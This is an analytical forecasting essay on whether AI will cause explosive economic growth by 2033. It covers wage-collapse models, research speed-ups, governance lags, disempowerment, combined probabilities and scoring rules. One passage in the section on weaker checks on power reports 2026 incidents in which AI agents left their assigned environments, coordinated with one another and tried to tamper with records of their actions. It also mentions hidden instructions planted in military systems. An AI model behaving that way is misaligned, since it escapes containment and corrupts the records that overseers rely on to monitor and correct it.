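Wages don't have to fall as machines take over more work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine needs for each. Producing anything requires the whole range of tasks, and machines take over harder ones as computing power grows. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises pay for the tasks that only people can do, but it also pushes displaced workers into those tasks, which lowers pay. Investors also buy more machines, which makes the remaining human work more valuable.

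Wages collapse if automation proceeds faster than investment. There are then more workers than are needed for the tasks only humans can do, so some people do work that machines can also do, and nobody earns more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines can do 61% of tasks and workers receive 66% of income. With their other starting values, their formula gives these changes in wages:

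| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if the capital stock stays the same | Wage if the capital stock doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | No change | Up 46% |
| 70% | Down 17% | Up 56% |
| 80% | Down 56% | Up 19% |
| 90% | Down 64% | Down 63% |
| 100% | Down 64% | Down 64% |

Wages can fall by at most 64%, at which point a worker earns the same as a machine. If the capital stock stays the same, wages fall this far once machines can do 82% of tasks. Output is then 31% higher than at the start, but workers' share of it has dropped from 66% to 18%.

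How soon wages collapse depends on how fast automation spreads. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete, and economic growth settles at 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Rapid growth in this model doesn't depend on well-paid workers, because the owners of capital keep reinvesting what they earn.

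In the previous section's path to yes, AI automates office work quickly and physical work slowly. Korinek and Suh simulate a similar case, in which a burst of automation leaves many harder tasks to people. In their simulation, wages collapse, then start growing again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. A yes in 2033 could therefore come while wages are at their lowest. But the simulated burst is much more abrupt than the path described here, so the drop by 2033 would probably be smaller. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also says that wages may decline even if full automation never arrives.

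Nothing like this has happened yet. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, while electricity and computers spread. Most executives in the 2026 survey also reported no effect on employment. But steady or rising wages in 2030 would be weak evidence against a later collapse, because wages in the 20-year simulation also rise at first. A fall in workers' share of income would be an earlier warning. When machines can do 80% of tasks and the capital stock has doubled, wages are still up 19%, but workers' share has fallen from 66% to 37%.

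Many economists expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. Korinek and Suh respond that a new job usually recombines old tasks. Writing instructions for an AI system was a new occupation, but it consists of defining a goal, drafting, reading and checking. People did these tasks before, and machines may learn to do them. The outcome therefore depends on whether some tasks stay out of machines' reach for a very long time. If enough of them do, wages in their model rise forever.

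That is the main reason a collapse might not follow. People might also keep judges, priests and lawmakers human even when machines could do the work, and enough such jobs would keep labour scarce. Limits on land and minerals, however, would hold wages down. If resources in fixed supply earn 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even when automation continues at its traditional pace, because investors eventually run out of useful ways to add capital.

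Someone who owns shares in AI companies could also see their income rise while their wages fall. But most people own little, so if machines replaced most workers, their incomes would depend on taxes and public payments. O'Neill and colleagues argue that governments would then need policies such as a wealth tax and a universal basic income to limit inequality and keep up demand for what AI produces.

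### A century of progress in a decade

Faster science is the main reason to hope for a broadly deployed intelligence explosion by 2033. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, a century of technological progress in ten years is more likely than not. They apply the growth equation for AI research to technology as a whole, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Research effort has been growing by about 4% a year, and at that rate the equation gives sustained productivity growth of 1.25% a year.

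Making progress ten times as fast first requires 21.5 times as much research effort, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. New ideas then also become harder to find at ten times the rate, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to maintain the pace. Ten years of this growth multiplies effort by about 29, for a total increase of roughly 620-fold.

AI could supply far more than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, because the number of chips available to run AI grows 2.5-fold and each chip can run ten times as many equally good systems. With the lower efficiency gain used earlier for the feedback loop, about 2.5-fold a year, effort could still grow sixfold. Their conservative case assumes fivefold growth a year, which over ten years multiplies research effort by about ten million. In their model, that is enough for more than three hundred years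 of progress.

But thinking is only part of research. Salaries make up about 70% of research spending, and much of the rest pays for equipment and materials. If laboratories and physical labour don't grow, the required increase in thinking is 3.73 times larger at the start, and thinking then has to grow about 43% faster than before. The total increase required is then about 7,400-fold rather than 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten-million-fold.

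The weak point is the assumption that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. The formula used earlier for researchers and computing power does not rely on that assumption. With a 70% weight on thinking, unlimited thinking could make science about 90 times as fast if ρ is −0.2, but only about four times as fast if ρ is −0.64. Nobody has measured ρ for science as a whole.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also report Phil Trammell's suggestion that researchers would take on the tasks easiest to divide first, so each extra researcher would help less than the last. On that assumption, ten million times the effort would make progress about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that this makes the case for a tenfold speed-up much less clear.

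How much a field speeds up depends on how far its results can be checked on a computer. Mathematicians can check proofs and programmers can run programs that way, but particle physicists need accelerators, and drug researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have needed about 80 years to match one year of its output. But its predictions lack some details that experiments reveal and that matter for how a drug works, and a promising drug still has to go through trials.

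They reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computing could outweigh a standstill in medicine. AI could also devote the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the most informative experiments, and simulations could replace some experiments altogether. These are good reasons to expect more knowledge, but the weak-links argument applies to how much people benefit from it, and patients would gain little from a century's worth of new mathematics if trials of their treatments still took as long as they do now.

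Most current evidence of AI doing research comes from digital work. According to Chan and colleagues, an automated system has generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. This is an early demonstration, and machine learning is one of the easiest fields to automate. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI and an 80% chance within thirty years.

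The test question leaves only about two years for changes to take effect. If AI matched the world's researchers in mid-2031 and progress immediately became ten times as fast, the world would make 25 years' worth of progress by the end of 2033. Much of it would still be proofs, designs and software, and new medicines and materials would mostly reach people after the deadline.

### Why attack may speed up more than defence

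The same research could also produce weapons, and defences may not arrive as quickly. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, distribute and administer a vaccine. Suppose a vaccine takes two months to design and ten months to test, make and deliver. If AI cuts the design time to a day, people still wait about ten months.

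Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in computer security, because both happen in software. An AI system that finds a flaw can also write the repair. That may protect a company that installs updates automatically, but a hospital with old equipment could take months to install a repair that took seconds to write. Some digital defences, like vaccines, would then be slow to deploy.

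Cheap machines could favour attackers too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a swarm of drones currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against. It estimates that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. The estimate covers only volume, and nobody can yet mass-produce such drones or make them find their targets.

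Even a purely defensive advance can be dangerous. A country with a missile shield that worked could attack first without fearing retaliation. Its rivals might expect this and strike before the shield was ready.

The evidence on digital attacks is already strong. In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into the systems of outside organisations. The argument about biological attacks rests mainly on reasoning about how long each step takes, and attackers have slow steps of their own. Someone who asks an AI system for a more dangerous virus still has to grow it, check that it behaves as designed, and avoid infection and arrest. AI can help with the instructions but can't make cells grow much faster.

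Defenders can also prepare before they know what the threat is. Protective equipment, ultraviolet lamps that kill germs indoors and systems that detect new outbreaks would help against many viruses, but they take years to build and install. In the worked path, the time to do this is 2027 to 2030, while the outside world still looks fairly normal. If governments wait until AI progress visibly accelerates in 2031, attackers could have better tools well before those defences are in place.

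### Slow governments and weaker checks on power

Governments would have to make harder decisions in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

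Lawmaking is slower still. If the acceleration becomes obvious in 2031 and legislators then start on a law that takes three years from first draft to enforcement, it will take effect in 2034, after the test question has resolved. AI advisers could speed up the drafting, but they can't shorten an election campaign or a court's timetable. Officials also may not have the best AI advisers. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models in 2025.

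Faster change could also weaken the checks that stop one person or group from taking control. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. If AI systems replace these people and obey whoever commands them, that restraint disappears. A company employee or a foreign government could hide instructions in a military system and take control of it later.

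By the deadline, the danger would lie mostly in surveillance, computer attacks and administration, which AI could carry out without robots. For example, an AI system could read intercepted messages and prepare arrest warrants. Robot soldiers would take longer because they need factories, and in the worked path factories build only 13 million robots in 2033 for the whole world economy.

Fast growth also makes a small lead more valuable. If two countries are on the same growth path but one is a year behind, the leader's economy is 3% larger at 3% annual growth, 10% larger at 10%, and twice as large if output doubles every year. A similar gap in military technology could tempt the leader to attack or lead its rival to strike first. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of AI to other countries and companies could preserve a balance, and that gains in fields where defence has the advantage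 could make conflict less likely. The risk of conflict probably depends more on how quickly rivals catch up than on how capable the leader becomes.

People could also lose control of the AI systems. As researchers hand over more of their work, they have fewer chances to notice a problem and less of the expertise needed to fix it. A system with harmful goals could pass them on to the successors it helps train. There is better evidence for this risk than for automated dictatorships. During the 2026 incidents, agents left their assigned environments, coordinated with one another and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Chan and colleagues add that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee.

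In those cases, people eventually discovered what had happened. AI could also speed up research into controlling AI, or become superhuman at mathematics and hacking years before it can outmanoeuvre people more generally. But nobody yet knows how to use one AI system to oversee another reliably, and companies will be tempted to rely on such oversight once their research moves too fast for people to follow.

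### Broad deployment compared with one laboratory

An intelligence explosion inside one laboratory would give very few people access to the best AI systems. If only a company's leaders and a few officials could consult an AI far better at strategy than anyone else's, the public would struggle to hold them to account. Broad deployment would give rivals, courts and newspapers comparable help. Millions of users would also discover faults that the company's own tests had missed. People who earned money from AI would have more to lose from a disaster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that richer societies have tended to spend more on safety.

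During an acceleration, wide use of AI still gives good warning about ordinary failures, but much less about the systems that matter most, because the public sees only what companies release. If progress is three times as fast as before and a company holds back its best model for six months, the public is behind by what used to be eighteen months of progress. The unreleased model might also have faults that don't appear in earlier ones.

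Wide access also gives more people dangerous abilities. Suppose one person in ten million would use AI to try to build a biological weapon. A laboratory with 5,000 staff would almost certainly employ nobody like that, but a billion users would include about a hundred. Companies that run a model on their own computers can refuse dangerous requests and block suspicious customers. They lose that control if anyone can download the model, and much of the world gets advanced AI through such downloads in the Take-off scenario described earlier.

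Dependence on AI may be the hardest problem to undo. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system tries to seize it. In their account, economies and governments serve people both because people vote and choose what to buy and because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed an educated workforce and a willing army. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to provide either.

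Competition pushes firms to let AI make decisions, because a firm that insists on human approval for each one loses customers to firms that don't. The winners can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. People also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over. A country that later wanted to stop relying on AI might then lack the engineers and administrators to manage without it.

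Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford basic necessities. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss because the economy would look healthy by the usual measures. It is compatible with a yes on part C.

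*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related danger, in which many small disruptions weaken a society that relies heavily on AI until one event causes a catastrophe. Testing each model before release would not be enough, because no single system is to blame. Preventing harm would largely fall to whoever manages AI's role in society and makes sure people can still meet their needs.

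The argument has gaps. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Many oil-funded states do neglect their citizens' political rights, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. A country with strong institutions might similarly stay democratic on AI money. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios and points out that they all assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Voters who are losing their jobs could interrupt that progress, at least while their votes still count.

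Gradual disempowerment would also probably take longer than the forecast window. In the worked path, AI has been able to take over whole office jobs for only about two years by 2033. The danger by then is that firms and ministries will have dismissed the staff and abandoned the procedures they would need to work without AI again. They could reduce this danger cheaply by keeping some people trained and having them practise regularly without AI, but competition would discourage them from paying for the training and practice.

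Broad deployment therefore seems to lower the risk of a sudden seizure of power but raise the risks of misuse and dependence. The worked path would bring both sets of risks within three years. Slower adoption would leave more time to find faults and preserve human skills, but part C would probably resolve no.

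## Combining the evidence into a probability

The worked path leads to a yes with only half a percentage point of growth to spare, but a forecast has to cover all the possible paths. There are too many to list, so a forecaster can describe a few views of how the world works, estimate the chance of each part of the test question under each view, and average the results.

### Averaging three views

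On the fast view, AI learns to choose its own research before 2030, a shortage of chips for experiments hardly slows progress, and AI workers fill existing jobs without much reorganisation. On the middle view, research speeds up but usually stays below three times its old pace, and firms take years to redesign their work. On the slow view, AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe it.

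The inputs below are illustrative. They fit the evidence loosely, but no model produced them, and they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

| View | Weight | A | B, if A happens | C, if A and B happen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25% | 60% | 85% | 60% | 30.6% |
| Middle | 50% | 30% | 70% | 30% | 6.3% |
| Slow | 25% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 0.6% |

The last column is the product of the three chances in each row. Its weighted average is 0.25 × 30.6% + 0.5 × 6.3% + 0.25 × 0.6%, or about 11%.

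Averaging each column before multiplying gives too low a probability, because the parts tend to be true together. The averages are 32.5% for A, 71% for B and 32.5% for C, and their product is 7.5%. But C only matters in worlds where A and B have already happened, and few of those are slow worlds. Given A and B, the weight on the fast view should rise from 25% to about 52% and the weight on the slow view should fall to 6%, which makes the chance of C 44%. The same correction raises the chance of B to 76%, and 32.5% × 76% × 44% is again 11%.

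Relying on the most likely view would be a worse mistake, since the middle view alone gives 6%. The fast view has only a quarter of the weight but contributes 70% of the answer. Its weight is therefore the input that matters most, as changing one input at a time shows:

| Input changed | Answer if it is 20 points lower | Answer if it is 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the fast view | 5.7% | 16.2% |
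| A or C on the fast view | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| A or C on the middle view | 8.9% | 13.1% |

(In the top row, the middle view keeps twice the weight of the slow one.) Part B matters much less, since making it certain on every view would raise the answer only to 14%. Studying whether AI can choose its own research and whether thinking can replace experiments would be more useful than adoption surveys, because the fast view differs from the others on those questions.

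A forecaster answering a yes-or-no question must give a single probability, but can also report how much it depends on debatable choices. Putting between 10% and 50% of the weight on the fast view gives probabilities from 7% to 18%. That range shows how much two sensible people could disagree while accepting the same table. It isn't a confidence interval, because there is no true probability to measure later.

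A forecaster can check an estimate against the base rate. Moving from a starting probability of 3% to 11% requires evidence about four times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled could plausibly supply much of that evidence. Someone who started at 1% would need evidence twelve times as likely, which is harder to find while world growth remains near 3%.

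Asking several people for the conditional chances separately would give better inputs. METR (2025) piloted this approach with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) to predict what would follow from several hypothetical developments in AI.

### Forecasts of related events

The test question is new, so nobody else has forecast it. Published forecasts cover related events, most of which could happen without the question resolving as a full yes. These forecasts are more useful as rough upper bounds on the probability than as competing estimates.

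The most recent expert survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May, the institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at an acceptable cost. The median expert said 80%. If most panellists do agree by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

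Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Spreading that chance evenly over the thirteen years from 2027 gives about an 11% chance by the end of 2033. This matches the example only by coincidence, because the panel's figure is for AGI alone. World growth of 10% probably requires AI at least that capable, so the median panellist should give the test question a probability well below 11%.

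The same panel seems less cautious when asked about impact. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that its impact will compare with the rise of humans. These add up to 35%, well above the 20% for AGI. Averages can exceed medians when a few people give very high answers, and people may also find it easier to imagine a huge impact than to agree that a demanding definition has been met.

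The AGI question is also weak because it asks what panellists will later agree on, not simply what will happen. An earlier question about AI progress had a similar problem, and the institute revised its report after critics explained the error, according to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The panel may also be too slow to react. Its median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a value of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

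A single median also leaves out much of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A forecaster who identified the best expert would therefore still have a very uncertain forecast.

AI Impacts surveyed far more people, but in 2023. Its median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in its 2022 survey, and its median for full automation of labour moved by 48 years, according to Sarma and colleagues. Answers that shifted this much in a year are weak evidence about 2033 now that they are three years old. Sarma and colleagues also cite limited data suggesting that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. Researchers may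 also overestimate progress, because people who expect a field to succeed are more likely to join it.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, change faster. The median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. That implies roughly even odds of AGI by the test question's deadline, but the site's criteria for AGI are easier to meet than most. If those odds are right, the example's 11% implies that AGI would lead to a full yes about one time in five. Metaculus forecasts have been well calibrated on short-term questions, but that is weak evidence that they are reliable for an unprecedented event.

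The AI Futures Project expects an important milestone, the "automated coder", sooner. This is AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) explains a simple way to reach such a date. It extrapolates the amount of uplift above 1, since an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes coding twice as fast, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that the milestone needs an uplift of about 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028.

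The date depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. If the current uplift were 1.2, near the results of METR's second trial, the amount above 1 would start at 0.2 and need 6.6 doublings, so the milestone would arrive in May 2029. If that amount also doubled every ten months instead of every five, the milestone would arrive in early 2032.

The project also extrapolates time horizons and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. I give that agreement less weight than he does, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. One of them lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%, partly to allow for problems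 the model leaves out. Automated coding would not satisfy part A if people still had to decide what to research.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They counted opinions but did not ask for probabilities. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

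Selection and incentives may bias both groups. People who expect an intelligence explosion tend to join the companies, which also need to impress investors, while academics risk ridicule if they take the idea seriously. The sample is also small and self-selected, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

The interviews are most useful on deployment. Of the 20 researchers with a clear opinion, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Researchers most often cited the risk of helping competitors as a reason for secrecy, and the need for revenue and investment as a reason for release. If those who expect internal use are right, even the fast view's 60% for part C may be too high.

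| Who | Event forecast | Forecast | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Slow to react |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better at every task | Median 2047 | Out of date, sensitive to wording |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by easier criteria | Median about 2033 | Narrow target |
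| One AI Futures author, August 2026 | Automated coder, with no deliberate slowdown | 60% by January 2030 | Committed to a view of fast progress |
| Researchers interviewed in 2025 | Automated AI research | No probabilities | Small, self-selected sample |

These dates are for different events, so averaging them would be meaningless. But a forecaster who defers to the expert panel would need strong assumptions about deployment to get far above 11%, and one who defers to the AI Futures forecast would need strong assumptions about deployment to get far below 11%.

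### Interest rates, share prices and investment

Interest rates should in principle reflect expected economic growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. In a common version of the standard economic model, each extra percentage point of expected consumption growth adds about one point to the inflation-adjusted interest rate.

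By that rule, an 11% chance of seven extra points of growth in 2033 would add about 0.8 points to the interest rate for that year. If the fast growth then continued, a ten-year bond bought at the end of 2026 would pay about 0.3 points more each year. Inflation fears or government borrowing could easily hide a change that small. A 60% chance would add about 1.7 points to the bond's yield, which would be harder to miss. The apparent lack of any such rise is evidence against high confidence in an explosion by 2033, but it hardly helps in choosing between 3% and 11%.

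Share prices are even harder to interpret, because they depend on which companies keep the profits. An AI company could be worth a great deal in an economy growing at 3%, and much less in an intelligence explosion if competition or taxes took most of its gains. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on 30 November 2026, the day its chief executive announced a delay to its next model, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. They had fallen the week before, so the rise could easily have been unrelated to investors' views on the speed of AI progress.

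Technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure, more than $300 billion in 2025, is another implicit forecast. Sarma and colleagues take it seriously because these companies lose money if they are wrong. But a project with a 10% chance of repaying twenty times its cost is a good investment, even though it will probably fail. Companies may also spend because they fear a rival getting there first. The spending therefore shows that they think very large profits from AI are possible, but they may not consider an intelligence explosion likely.

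### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord concludes from this disagreement that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He forecasts when AI will arrive that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives about a one in five chance within five years, which suggests roughly 30% by the end of 2033. If a third of those cases also met the test question's criteria, the chance of a yes would be about 10%.

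His main reason is that well-informed people from different fields have argued about the timing for years without converging. Anyone who picks a narrow range of dates has to believe their own judgement is unusually good and most of these people are wrong. The experts are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave 2028 as the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, but only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range extended beyond 2050.

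Ord suggests that mixing several experts' distributions is a reasonable way to form one's own. The three-view table does this on a small scale, and the result stays broad because every view gets some weight.

A broad range gives little information about a particular deadline. An 80% range from 3 to 100 years is compatible with almost any probability between 10% and 90% by 2033, so a forecaster still has to decide how much of the probability falls before 2033. Experts may also base their estimates on one another's. If three people have all adopted a fourth person's estimate, counting them as four independent forecasts gives that estimate too much weight. To avoid this problem, one AI safety researcher usually reports numbers close to his own view before deferring to others. He puts full automation of AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

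Another critic objected that Ord's threshold is too vague, because people could dispute for years whether AI is able to take over. Ord replied that even with a measurable milestone, someone would still have to forecast how it relates to the dangers that matter. The test question will get a clear answer, but AI could become very dangerous without satisfying part C.

Ord warns against planning around whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt. Waiting for certainty doesn't work either, because by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late for anything but crude responses. He recommends that governments prepare more for early arrival than the probabilities alone would suggest.

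But he also defends slow projects. A book that takes five years to have an effect has about a one in five chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80% of its expected value. It is still the better choice if, arriving in time, it would do at least a quarter more good than the best quick project. The same AI safety researcher disagrees with this emphasis and thinks most people in the field should concentrate on early arrival, because the danger is greater, fewer people are ready, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present one.

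An 11% chance of a broadly deployed intelligence explosion by 2033 is high enough that a government should have a plan for one, but too low to justify rebuilding its pension system around it.

### From what is feasible to what will happen

AI Futures now states that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. The illustrative inputs rest on a similar assumption, so 11% is too high if governments or companies slow AI down. The figures from the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus shouldn't be lowered for this reason, because those forecasters were predicting what will actually happen.

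The pauses of 2026 have been short. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access in September, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the release of one model and would delay another's main training run by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects are continuing and that Anthropic may extend the delay in January.

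Even a short delay can matter near a deadline. Delaying everything after 2026 in the worked path by six weeks would reduce growth in 2033 from 10.5% to about 10.1%, and an eight-week delay would reduce it to just below 10%. In faster paths to yes, a delay of a few weeks would not change the outcome.

Rules that apply to every generation of AI would have a much larger effect. Amodei has asked Congress to stop developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days. If a generation would otherwise take three months, a 90-day wait that couldn't overlap with other work would double that time, leaving two generations a year instead of four. With a fixed stock of chips, each generation would then have to improve software about 256-fold, instead of sixteenfold, to satisfy part A. Companies would presumably use the wait for other research, which would reduce the effect, but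 the rule could still determine whether part A is satisfied.

Support for slowing AI development has broadened. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government for ways to slow AI if necessary (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). OpenAI's leaders have called for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. A September poll found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Democrats will control Congress from January 2027.

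Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have made the strongest proposal, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department for AI, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

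A law like that looks unlikely soon. AP reports that members of Congress haven't agreed on the main elements of a bill, and President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. He can veto legislation until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. But in the worked path, full automation of AI research arrives at the end of 2029, under the next president. Another serious incident could also change opinion quickly.

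An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese companies. AI Futures cites an estimate that the best Chinese models are about four months behind on the ECI, though it suspects the true gap is larger. If China kept going, a one-year American pause might affect which country satisfied part A more than whether any country did. Tighter limits on chip exports, which Amodei supports, would make that less likely.

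A forecaster can add all this to the three views. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of a serious slowdown before 2033 is 40% on the fast view, 25% on the middle view and 10% on the slow view, and that a slowdown cuts the probability of a yes by three quarters. The overall probability then falls from 11% to 8%, with a range of 5% to 13% across the same range of weights on the fast view.

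Applying the average slowdown risk of 25% to every view would give 9%, which is slightly too high. Governments are most likely to intervene when AI is advancing fast and causing alarm, and most of the chance of a yes comes from those scenarios.

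## Scoring the forecast and updating it

A forecast made in December 2026 will soon be out of date, because evidence will keep arriving until the test question resolves. The forecaster has to decide how much each piece of news should change the probability. The final answer won't help them much in learning to do this, since it comes only once, at the end. If the answer is no, people who said 1%, 11% and 30% can all claim to have been right.

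### Scoring rules

The usual measure of a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Under this rule, forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. If someone thinks an event has a 10% chance and says so, their expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09. Saying 0% to sound decisive raises it to 0.10, and saying 30% to sound alarmed raises it to 0.13.

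One result can't show which of two sensible forecasts was better. If the test question resolves no, a 3% forecast will score 0.001 and an 11% forecast 0.012. If it resolves yes, they will score 0.94 and 0.79. Both scores depend far more on the outcome than on the difference between the forecasts.

The Brier score also barely separates very low probabilities. If the event happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.98 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is 4.6 for 1%, 6.9 for 0.1% and infinite for 0%. This larger gap makes it more useful to people who disagree about whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

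### Building a record from shorter questions

Calibration only becomes visible over many forecasts, so a forecaster needs questions that resolve sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* shows how to derive them from a distant prediction. It makes Anthropic's prediction precise enough to be wrong, then works out what would have to happen along the way. For the test question, a first set might look like this:

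| Part | Question about 2027 | Where recent trends lead |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does the best public ECI score rise by at least 20 points? | About 16 points |
| B | Do at least 31% of US firms report using AI in December? | About 31% |
| C | Do OpenAI and Anthropic together reach $300 billion in annual revenue? | About $400 billion |
| C | Does world output grow by at least 3.5%? | About 3% |

Each answer has to be a probability, because readers can't judge a forecaster's record from hits and misses alone. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, deserves credit for grading its own predictions in public. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Getting 48% fully right is a poor record if the writers were 90% sure of each prediction, but a good one if they were 50% sure.

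The record also has to be long. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to events that happen 20% of the time. Over 20 such forecasts, there is about a one in five chance that two or fewer of the events happen, which would look like good calibration. Over 100 forecasts, the chance of ten or fewer is under 1%. These figures assume that the questions are independent, but one unusually strong model could resolve a dozen AI questions in a week.

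Even a long forecasting record might not carry over to 2033. The forecaster Nuño Sempere explains in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that people who answer many short-term questions learn that things usually change more slowly than they expect. Expecting slow change helps with questions about next month, but it may mislead forecasters about whether the pace of change will itself change.

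Scoring can reinforce the habit of rounding small risks down to zero. If a worldwide catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years pass without one. If so, someone who forecast 0% every year would have a perfect score, slightly better than someone who correctly forecast 2%.

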